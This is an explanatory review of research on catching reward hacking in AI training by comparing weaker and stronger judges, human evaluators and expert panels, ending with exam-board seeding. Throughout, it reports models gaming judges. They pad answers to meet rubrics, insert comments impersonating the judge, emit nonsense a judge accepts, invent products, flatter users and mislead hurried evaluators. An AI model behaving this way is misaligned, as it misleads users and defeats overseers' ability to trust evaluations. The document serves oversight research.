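The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10. The whole panel rejects only one of them, the side-effects criterion, which has a weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 4/10, or 40%. The last criterion does not count because its credit is not new. Requiring unanimous rejection keeps the estimate low, since one lenient judge is enough to clear a criterion.

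| Training run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong judge | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Runs on the medical task with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the result does not seem to be limited to one small model.

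With the weak judge, the panel rejected 39% of new medical credit and 63% of new science credit at the first checkpoint, while the panel's own score for the model was still rising. An alarm set at 35%, for example, would have gone off immediately in both weak-judge runs and would not have helped the developer decide when to stop. A rise of more than about five points would have separated the weak-judge runs from the strong-judge runs, but two healthy runs are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

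Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit by cause. In 36% the judge counted a partly met requirement as fully met, in 35% it treated something the answer only implied as stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. This mix barely changed during training, although the number of cases grew. It was also similar for both judges, even though the weak judge gave about seven times as much undeserved credit. Someone who read a sample of the disputes looking for a new kind of mistake would probably have missed the problem.

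The panel was better than the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, but not clearly better than the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, so it may not count as an upper tier when it checks the strong judge. In a separate test that compared verdicts with those of medical and science experts, the panel's members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 and 75 in the two subjects, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both. The close agreement in the strong-judge runs may partly reflect similar mistakes by the panel and the judge.

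### Which measure peaked first

Mahmoud and colleagues also ran a downstream evaluation of the medical runs at every 50th step, using 1,000 examples from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor a panel member, graded the responses.

| Step | Panel's score, weak-judge run | HealthBench, weak-judge run | HealthBench, strong-judge run |
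|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.6% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 150 | 35.8% | 27.5% | 28.5% |
| 200 | 36.5% | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 250 | 37.9% | 29.1% | 30.7% |
| 300 | 36.9% | 28.2% | 31.7% |
| 350 | 37.9% | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 36.0% | 27.7% | 31.6% |

With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. The panel's score peaked between steps 250 and 350, so a developer who plotted only the panel's average would have seen the decline later than one who ran the benchmark. But the curves are fairly flat around their peaks and each setting was run only once, so another run might reverse the order of the peaks.

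The exploitation rate might have been a better early warning than the panel's average. Mahmoud and colleagues say it climbed while the two rewards diverged and then levelled off, so much of the rise may have come before step 200. They report how far the rate rose over the whole run, but they did not test it as a warning, compare its timing with HealthBench's or set an alarm threshold.

They did examine the timing of another measure, the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge. They gave the model the rubric and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how likely the same model would have been to write those answers without the rubric:

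self-internalization gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

A token is a word or part of a word. If the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to write the kind of answer without the rubric that it would write with it. The answers written with the rubric are a useful target because the panel scored them far higher than the model's ordinary answers throughout training.

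The measure followed the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 in the four main runs. Its timing was less impressive for an early warning. On the medical task with the weak judge, the peaks fell as follows:

| Model size | Self-internalization gap peaked | Panel's score peaked |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Step 250 | Step 250 |
| 14 billion parameters | Step 200 | Step 200 |
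| 32 billion parameters | Step 325 | Step 400 |

With two ties and one lead, the measure looks like a coincident signal. For the smallest model, its peak came 50 steps after HealthBench's. A peak is also hard to recognise at the time, because the developer has to wait for several lower values to confirm it. The measure's main advantage is that it found a similar stopping point to the panel without any calls to the panel. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no signal to stop.

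### When every judge reads the same rubric

In the strong-judge runs, the model learned to write answers that the panel rated poorly when it judged without the rubric. None of these measures revealed the problem. The training judge and the panel stayed close, the exploitation rate did not rise, and HealthBench improved until step 350.

Mahmoud and colleagues gave the three panel judges pairs of medical answers, one from the original model and one from the model trained with the strong judge. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show why:

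| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and under 9% to things it should avoid. The model responded by lengthening its answers from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, and the longer answers contained more claims, including more false ones.

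The training judge and the panel shared an error in practice, giving credit for the same padding because they had the same instructions. HealthBench could not expose this error either, because it also scores answers with rubrics.

Some of the reversal may come from the wording of the instructions, because the judges without a rubric were told to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. On HealthBench prompts the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts, though all three judges still agreed on the direction. Changing what the judges looked for produced far more disagreement than replacing a good judge with a panel, which is a reason to give the upper tier its own instructions and not just a more capable model.

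### Forecasting reward hacking on single prompts

Averages over hundreds of prompts may also hide hacking that affects only a few. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) tracked 64 prompts as small models, about the size of the 2019 language model GPT-2, were trained. A reward model supplied the proxy reward. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main judge, and GPT-4o-mini, the second judge, each rated the answers' helpfulness from 1 to 10.

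Abahana compared answers to the same prompt at successive checkpoints and classified each of 1,920 transitions by the direction in which the scores moved:

| Proxy reward | Main judge's score | Abahana's label | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment | 100 |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking | 127 |
| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse | 99 |
| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment | 122 |
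| Unchanged | Unchanged | Conservative stagnation | 748 |
| One changed, the other did not | | Mixed or ambiguous | 724 |

A separate label, evaluator gaming, applies to any transition in which the two judges' scores moved in opposite directions.

In 3 of 12 training settings, the averages showed no reward hacking, although some individual prompts did. In one answer about tax software, for instance, the proxy reward rose while both judges' ratings fell sharply, because the model had started recommending invented products called "UberTax" and "LyftTax".

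Many of the other cases may be noise. When both scores moved, they moved in opposite directions 249 times and in the same direction 199 times, which is not far from the even split that two unrelated, randomly fluctuating scores would produce. Each judge rated each answer only once, and a language model's answers to the same prompt can vary in quality by chance. With 64 prompts, a few would meet the definition of reward hacking by chance at almost any checkpoint.

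Abahana then tried to forecast reward hacking from information available before each transition. A logistic regression, which turns several measurements into a probability, reached an ROC-AUC of 0.821. This means that, given one random transition with reward hacking and one without, the model assigns the first a higher risk about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is one of the few direct attempts at an early warning. Its inputs include disagreement between a stronger and a weaker judge, but the coefficients give little support to disagreement as a signal.

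| Measurement before the transition | Coefficient | Effect of one standard deviation more on the odds of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Main judge's score | +0.959 | Multiplied by 2.6 |
| Proxy reward | −0.432 | Multiplied by 0.65 |
| Disagreement between the judges | −0.210 | Multiplied by 0.81 |

More disagreement between the judges was associated with a lower risk of reward hacking. The simple counts show the same pattern, with the judges' scores moving in opposite directions in 11.8% of reward-hacking transitions and 15.0% of stable ones. Abahana warns against reading the coefficients causally because the measurements are related, but nothing in these results suggests that the judges diverged more before hacking.

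The two larger coefficients may reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low score to be followed by a more ordinary one. A transition counts as reward hacking only if the judge's score falls and the proxy reward rises. A lucky high rating is likely to fall next time, and an unlucky low reward is likely to rise. A rating of 1 cannot fall. A model could therefore forecast the label fairly well by learning how scores tend to move, even if it learned nothing specific to hacking.

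The test was also easier than a real forecast would be. Abahana divided the transitions at random, so the same prompts and training runs appear in both the training and test data. The same answer can appear in both, as the end of one transition and the start of the next. Reward hacking made up only 6.6% of the test cases, so most of the model's warnings were false alarms despite the high ROC-AUC. A more convincing test would use new prompts and runs, and measure whether the judges' disagreement improves on a forecast that uses only the earlier scores.

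### A late collapse and a few true answers

Some training runs appear to go well for a long time before they fail. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts asked an evaluator model "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of its probability of answering "Yes" as the reward. In the main experiment, the model being trained evaluated its own answers. Its accuracy on school maths problems rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly matching that of a model trained with the true answers.

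Rentschler and Roberts then kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic, repeatedly stating the final answer or using phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Training with the four evaluators described earlier collapsed in the same way because most of them accepted the same empty phrases.

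A small number of correct answers helped accuracy far more than the extra evaluators did. When the researchers included the correct answer in the evaluator's instructions for 10% of the training prompts, accuracy stayed stable. At 1%, or about one of the 96 prompts in each update, it declined only slightly.

The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few were enough. An evaluator that gives "Yes" a probability of 99% produces a reward of −0.01, while one that detects a wrong answer and gives "Yes" 0.1% produces −6.9. Over a hundred prompts, one such penalty lowers the average reward by about 0.07, which is roughly what the model would gain by raising the evaluator's confidence in "Yes" from 92% to 99% on all of them.

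These prompts resemble anchor items, but Rentschler and Roberts used them to correct the training. The prompts could also be used to monitor it, by comparing the evaluator's verdicts with and without the correct answer. This would give a tier gap on 1% of the prompts with almost no extra work, and a rise in that gap might show that the model was learning to persuade the evaluator. Rentschler and Roberts did not track this gap over time.

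A collapse may leave little time to react. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a model that learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or a debating opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. Someone who checked the model only at the halfway point and the end would not have seen the behavior until it was nearly universal.

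### Runs that measure when hacking begins

To test an early warning properly, researchers need to know when hacking started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known flaw to the reward. The training reward was one judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5, which a second judge gave whenever the answer had a particular feature, such as praise of itself or certain favoured words.

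Six of eight runs developed hacking, and the starting points differed widely:

| Rewarded feature | Instruction-following task | Medical task |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Blessing phrases | No hacking | Step 68 |
| Particular format | Step 301 | No hacking |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

Models generally exploited features sooner when those features already tended to appear in good answers. Early in such a run, the model is rewarded both for getting better and for using the feature, so the gap could widen while quality is still improving.

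These runs cannot show whether a gap gives early warning, because the gap is part of how the starting point is defined. The starting point is the first step at which the gap between the total reward and the ordinary score has passed a threshold and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers, so the gap cannot pass its threshold any later than that. The gap is also artificial, since with a bonus of 0.5 it always equals half the share of answers that have the feature. A real gap between judges contains noise and several biases at once.

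On HealthBench, the model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, against 47.4 for a model trained without the flaw. But a general benchmark can miss hacking completely. On Arena-Hard, where an AI model compares answers, some of the hacked models did better than their clean counterparts. After training on instruction-following, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the clean one 8.5.

The team also built an AI agent that reads the training logs and estimates when hacking began, without seeing the ordinary score separately. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps. The agent is useful for investigations, but it works only after the event because it compares early answers with late ones. All six runs in the comparison contained hacking, so the result doesn't provide a false-alarm rate.

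Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, made their predictions before training a small model on maths problems. An AI judge compared each answer to the correct one. These judges sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, they measured how often the model produced it and how often the judge accepted it, then multiplied the two rates to get what they call exposure. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that makes up 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time would receive about three undeserved rewards per step.

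In the main experiment, the model exploited the judge in 12 of 36 runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right pattern in only six. Doubling exposure roughly halved the time before a pattern took hold. In later runs, all nine correctly predicted patterns took hold within the range of steps Lyu and colleagues had recorded in advance.

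When a judge accepts a wrong answer, it disagrees with the answer key. Measuring this disagreement on a fixed set of items shows which mistakes the judge would reward, but not which ones the model is likely to make. Overall accuracy was a particularly poor guide to whether the model would exploit a judge. One judge was 97.9% accurate and another 93.3%, but on hard problems the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one. A developer who chose the judge with the lower disagreement rate would have chosen the one the model exploited more often.

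The experiment was artificial in an important way, because Lyu and colleagues first trained the model on examples that contained these patterns. The original model almost never produced them (19 cases in about 175,000 answers). Exposure predicts only which pattern comes first, and in several runs another pattern that the judge accepted more readily took over later.

Exploitation happened only on hard problems. When a model rarely gets the right answer, a nonsense answer that the judge wrongly accepts may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, and training then reinforces it strongly. A developer deciding where to use an expensive judge could therefore choose hard prompts, which would be more likely than a sample of all prompts to show an early rise in the gap.

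Timing may be harder to predict in other settings. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of models that learn to write code, reports that the initial rate of hacking does not by itself determine when hacking becomes dominant. The point at which hacking started varied substantially between training recipes and even between repeated runs of the same recipe, so the paper predicts a range of likely starting points from a handful of smaller runs. This variation makes it harder to rely on a lead time from a single run, such as the 50-step difference between HealthBench and the panel's score.

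### Signals that do not come from a second judge

Disagreement can also arise between the reward and the model itself. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) puts the proxy reward for an answer and the original model's probability of writing it on the same scale, then compares them. A large difference means training will push the model towards an answer it would rarely give, or away from one it would often give.

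The reward model's push is sometimes helpful. In one example from Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, the original model was unlikely to give a safe reply to a question about violence, and the reward model correctly favoured that reply. In another, the reward model favoured advice on hiding toxic waste because its training had not covered that kind of harm. The difference was large in both cases, so the score cannot be used to distinguish a good push from a bad one. The researchers therefore send the most disputed answers to people, which improved the trained models in two tasks. They use disagreement to choose which answers people should read, rather than to decide when to raise an alarm.

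A more ambitious alternative is to measure whether a model seeks high grades at all. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a model that aims for a high grade and one that aims to do what its developers intend will act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Disagreement between judges cannot distinguish the two models in those cases, because their answers are the same.

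To test whether a model is seeking reward, the researchers make two copies of a checkpoint and train each on thousands of invented documents. One copy learns that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leaders value honesty. The other learns the reverse. Both copies then face a task they can finish only by breaking a promise. If each copy does what it believes the grader rewards, the model is seeking reward.

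They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The tendency to side with the grader also trended upward across 14 coding evaluations. In a separate test on gpt-oss-120b, a version trained to hack rewards shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

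In principle, this signal could move before any tier gap does, because it does not depend on the model finding a mistake in the judge, but this is untested. It is much slower and more expensive to collect than a second set of scores, because every comparison requires two extra training runs, each on about 20 million tokens of documents. A developer might use it at a few important checkpoints and rely on cheaper signals in between.

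## Experiments with people of unequal time and expertise

Most of the judges in these training runs were AI models. A developer who compares users with experts also assumes that an answer can mislead an amateur or a hurried reader without misleading an expert. If it misleads both, the gap between their judgments won't widen. If experts disagree among themselves as much as they disagree with users, a gap is hard to interpret.

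### Hurried evaluators before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on two tasks. In one, based on the QuALITY reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, based on the APPS benchmark, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

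The rewards imitated human judgement. For the reading task, the team used either a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, or a general one, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programming task, the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for their problem, because a pilot study found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

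Human evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions per task. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check each reading answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. People without a time limit had created the answer key by answering the reading questions and writing a much larger set of tests for the programs.

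| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column, the false-positive rate, covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. In the first setting, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

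With the general reward, approval rose by 9.4 points and correctness fell by 1.8, so the tier gap between the evaluators and the answer key widened by 11.2 points. The disagreement rate, which here is the evaluators' error rate, rose by only 7.4 points. The share of answers that were wrong but approved rose by about nine points, but the share that were correct but rejected fell slightly, which partly offset the rise in the disagreement rate. The tier gap was therefore the more sensitive measure.

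The evaluators still took care, using the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540). But the trained models' mistakes were harder to find. On the reading task, the models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers. Their incorrect programs were more tangled and could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

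However, no group of experts judged the same outputs, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study evaluators of differing ability. The experiment checks hurried people's judgments against an answer key, and a specialist reading the same persuasive argument might have made some of the same mistakes.

### A dispute about how the models were trained

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code for the reading task and found that the training had cut the passages short. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage, so the training could make answers more convincing but not more accurate. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training, their model chose the same letter about 98% of the time,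 whatever the question.

They then reran the setting with the general reward, using a newer model and giving the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance and the hacking did not return. The missing text explains why the original model didn't improve, but does not by itself explain the hacking. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, where the training had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

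*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that common training software also shortens texts, and that a reward model that isn't shown the passage imitates people who don't have time to check a long document.

The human results remain good evidence that a persuasive model can fool people who have three minutes to check it, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such a model. The dispute also suggests that a gap is most likely to open on tasks where the model has little chance of earning the reward by doing the task well. This fits Lyu and colleagues' maths experiments, in which models exploited the judge only on hard problems.

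### The same person before and after the outcome

People can also judge badly because they don't yet know how things will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with a shopping chatbot. The customer needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the chatbot. The team trained one version on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, in which the customer found out whether the purchase met the requirement. A language model played the customer during training, and 200 people then tried the finished chatbots.

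True utility was 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Ratings used in training | Users' immediate rating (1–5) | Users' rating after the outcome (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

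This is a clear case of error by the lower tier, because people changed their own minds when they learned the facts. The immediate ratings did not show that one chatbot was much worse. The gap between immediate and later ratings differed by 1.11 points between the chatbots, and the later ratings alone differed by 1.06, so a developer who had the later ratings would hardly need the gap. A shop that tracked returned goods might also notice the problem just as soon, because the later ratings take time to arrive.

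### Who prefers agreeable answers

Users can rate sycophantic answers highly because they want agreement, as well as because they lack time or knowledge. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied both people's choices and the preference models trained on them. They analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data, which GPT-4 had labelled for 23 features. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

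Sharma and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of replies to someone who believed one of 266 misconceptions. One reply corrected the mistake and explained it, and the other agreed persuasively. The workers could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. On the hardest misconceptions, the preference model used to train Claude 2 chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. The workers did not necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves, so their mistakes probably came from ignorance more than from a wish for agreement.

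Later work suggests that the preference for agreement depends heavily on who is judging. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared three sets of human choices and separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. The figures below are the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

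| User's claim | Crowd workers (HH-RLHF) | Users (Chatbot Arena) | Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement was harmless because the user was right. The groups differ most in the bottom row, where Chatbot Arena's users strongly favoured answers that wrongly agreed, while the other two groups hardly did or did the opposite. A developer looking for sycophancy might therefore learn more from a gap on disputed personal questions than from one averaged over all questions. But the groups judged different answers to different prompts, so the table does not measure a tier gap directly.

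*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* comes closer to a comparison with independent judges. In two of its three experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict described on a Reddit forum, where readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own. Participants who received sycophantic replies rated them higher, became 25–62% more convinced that they were right, and became 10–28% less willing to make amends. They may not have noticed the flattery, since Fortune (2026) reports that participants rated both kinds of reply about equally objective. Because the Reddit readers judged the poster's conduct rather than the AI's reply, the size of the gap between participants' ratings and those of independent judges remains unknown.

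Novices can also miss sycophancy in technical work. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people new to machine learning tried to fix faulty code with an AI assistant. A highly sycophantic assistant reinforced their misconceptions and led them to rely on it too much. They did poorly, but most said they had not noticed the sycophancy.

### Preferences that are not mistakes

Some people knowingly choose a chatbot for reasons other than the usefulness of its advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and picked one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. An expert who rates only the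 advice would disagree with these people without either side being wrong.

Naveed and Fain found a similar preference. In policy discussions with 200 people, the version told to put accuracy first scored 0.78 points lower than the ordinary model for respect on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.53 to 1.03), 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The instructions affected the model's tone as well as how readily it agreed, so users may have objected to the tone. In the separate email study, with 198 people, an automated grader scored the finished emails almost the same for quality, so the accuracy-first version's advice was not obviously more useful, at least on an easy task.

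One way to separate error from taste is to give the lower tier more time or information and ask again. Liang and colleagues' shoppers changed their ratings when they learned what they had bought, which indicates error. If users still prefer the warmer answer after seeing an expert's objections, the two tiers probably want different things. A developer then has to decide which tier the product should serve, and can't make that decision from monitoring statistics.

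### Lay people and clinicians judging the same answers

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared how clinically trained raters and lay people judged the same AI replies. The researchers took Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each one in its ordinary style, as a friend and as a therapist. Raters looked for soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user's account of who or what was to blame). Two clinically trained raters coded 60 replies, and 94 lay people rated those and 30 more, about three people per reply.

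| Agreement between | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two clinical raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Individual lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Lay average and clinical average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Two automated judges | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The values are weighted kappas, which count close ratings as partial agreement, except in the lay raters' row, which uses a similar statistic. On soothing and reframing, the clinical raters agreed much better with each other than with the lay average, as expected if expertise mattered. On endorsing, the behaviour closest to sycophancy, the lay average matched the clinical average about as well as one clinical rater matched the other. Averages are less noisy than single ratings, so this does not show that the lay raters are equal to the clinicians, but it leaves little basis for treating one tier as correct. The automated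 judges agreed far better on endorsing than the clinicians did, which may reflect shared errors as much as accuracy.

Chi and colleagues also examined the 30 cases where both clinical raters found endorsement. A majority of the lay raters found it in 18 of them (60%, interval 42% to 75%). Where both clinicians found no endorsement, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. Leaving out the disputed cases makes the reference more trustworthy, but it also removes the cases where clinicians would have disagreed with each other.

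These rates allow an estimate of how a tier gap would respond to an update. Suppose that the update raises the share of replies with endorsement from 20% to 40%, and that experts identify it perfectly. The lay majority would report endorsement in 0.60 × 20% + 0.14 × 80% = 23.2% of replies before the update and 32.4% after it. The gap (lay minus expert) would move by about 11 points, from +3.2 to −7.6, while the experts' count would rise by 20. The gap would move less because lay people would also notice part of the increase. Since the sampling noise in the two measures would be about the same, the experts' count alone would be the better alarm.

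Asking for general ratings would not have helped. Automated judges found more endorsement in the friend's replies than in the therapist's, but lay people rated the two almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. The clinicians did not rate helpfulness, so it isn't clear that they would have preferred the therapist's replies. Chi and colleagues point out that endorsement is sometimes appropriate, for example when someone really has been treated unfairly.

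### When experts disagree among themselves

Experts agree more about facts than about style in other fields too. In *MATRI* (2026), up to three medical experts rated each of a maternal-health assistant's answers. Their weighted kappa was 0.45 for correctness but only 0.14 for the quality of communication. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports a similar pattern for summaries. Agreement among experts, on a statistic comparable to kappa, was 0.80 for whether a summary was consistent with its source and 0.40 for whether it picked out the relevant points. Agreement between experts and crowd workers never exceeded 0.25, though poor quality control of the workers could explain part of that difference.

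A gap in factual accuracy is therefore easier to interpret than a gap in overall quality. With a vague question, the result may depend mostly on which experts happened to be available. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated AI-written management advice, and the average correlation between two of them was just 0.158. If r is the average correlation between two raters, a standard formula estimates the reliability of the average of k raters as

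k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

This gives 0.36 for three such experts and 0.75 for all 16. If a developer used three of them as the upper tier, the gap would change whenever one was replaced.

The formula treats disagreement as noise around a common view. If eight managers value caution and eight value speed, averaging their scores gives a stable number that represents neither group. Adding experts makes the average more precise without making it more correct.

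Two panels of experts can also disagree with each other. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a group of AI judges agreed more closely with the original expert panels than a second human panel did, on every quality they rated. The second panel rescored only 30 cases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a developer should measure how much two expert panels differ before drawing strong conclusions from a gap between experts and users.

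One person's expertise also varies by subject. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) argues that the reliability of feedback depends on both the evaluator and the part of the task they are judging. A doctor in the upper tier may be a better judge than a user of answers about dosage, but no better on insurance. If the data drifted towards insurance questions, the gap between the tiers would therefore change.

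### Comparisons repeated during training

Nearly all of these studies compare groups only once, so they can show that a gap exists but not that it widens before harm appears. Wen and colleagues measured the gap before and after training, which shows that it widened but not when. Liang and colleagues tracked satisfaction and true utility throughout training and saw satisfaction rise as utility fell, but they used a language model in place of the customer.

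*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer series with real people, though on a task without language. A simulated figure learned to stand, walk or run from comparisons between pairs of its movements. In one version, 50 people judged each pair and the majority decided. In the other, a program always chose the movement with the higher true score, which makes it an ideal upper tier. The people and the program each gave feedback in ten rounds, the last at step 190,000. A performance of 1.0 means the figure did as well as one trained directly on the true score.

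| Task | Performance up to step 190,000 (people / program) | Performance afterwards (people / program) | Agreement between people and program in the last rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.96 | Rose slightly |
| Walk | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.91 | Fell |
| Run | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.60 | Rose slightly |

Until the last round, the two kinds of feedback produced almost equal performance, even on the standing task, where people and the program agreed least. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that similar results did not require close agreement on labels. Some disagreements were evidently over pairs that had little effect on what the figure learned, so an alarm based on the disagreement rate could have gone off while training was going well.

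After the last round, the figures trained by people fell behind on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people found it harder to choose once both movements looked nearly right. Agreement fell only on the walking task, at about the time performance began to diverge. On the standing task, where the loss was largest, agreement rose slightly, so a developer monitoring agreement would have had no warning.

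## Senior and junior markers in examinations

Examination boards compare junior markers with senior ones throughout every marking season, on a far larger scale than these experiments. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, reports that students wrote more than 17 million scripts in the summer of 2025 for GCSEs, AS and A levels, the main school examinations for 16- to 18-year-olds. The boards filled about 73,000 examiner contracts to mark them. Senior examiners cannot reread that much work, so the boards compare the two tiers on a small sample of answers.

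Junior and senior examiners are much closer to each other than users and doctors are. The average examiner has taught for 20 years and examined for 10, according to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), and both tiers follow the same mark scheme. A disagreement between them is therefore more likely to come from a marking error than from a difference in taste. But if the mark scheme rewards the wrong thing, both tiers will reward it too, as the AI judges that shared a rubric did.

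### How seeding works

Most boards check on-screen marking by a method called seeding. As Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira (2016) explain in *Marking consistency metrics*, senior examiners choose some students' answers and agree a definitive mark for each. The marking software then mixes these answers, called seeds, into every marker's work at unpredictable times. Seeds typically make up about 5% of the answers a marker sees. The marker does not know which answers are seeds or what marks the seniors gave them.

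The board then compares the marker's mark with the definitive mark, allowing some tolerance. For example, if the definitive mark is 5 out of 8 and the tolerance is one mark, a marker who gives 4, 5 or 6 continues marking. A marker who gives 3 may receive guidance or retraining, or have to stop. The board may also recheck that person's earlier marking. The student gets the definitive mark in any case.

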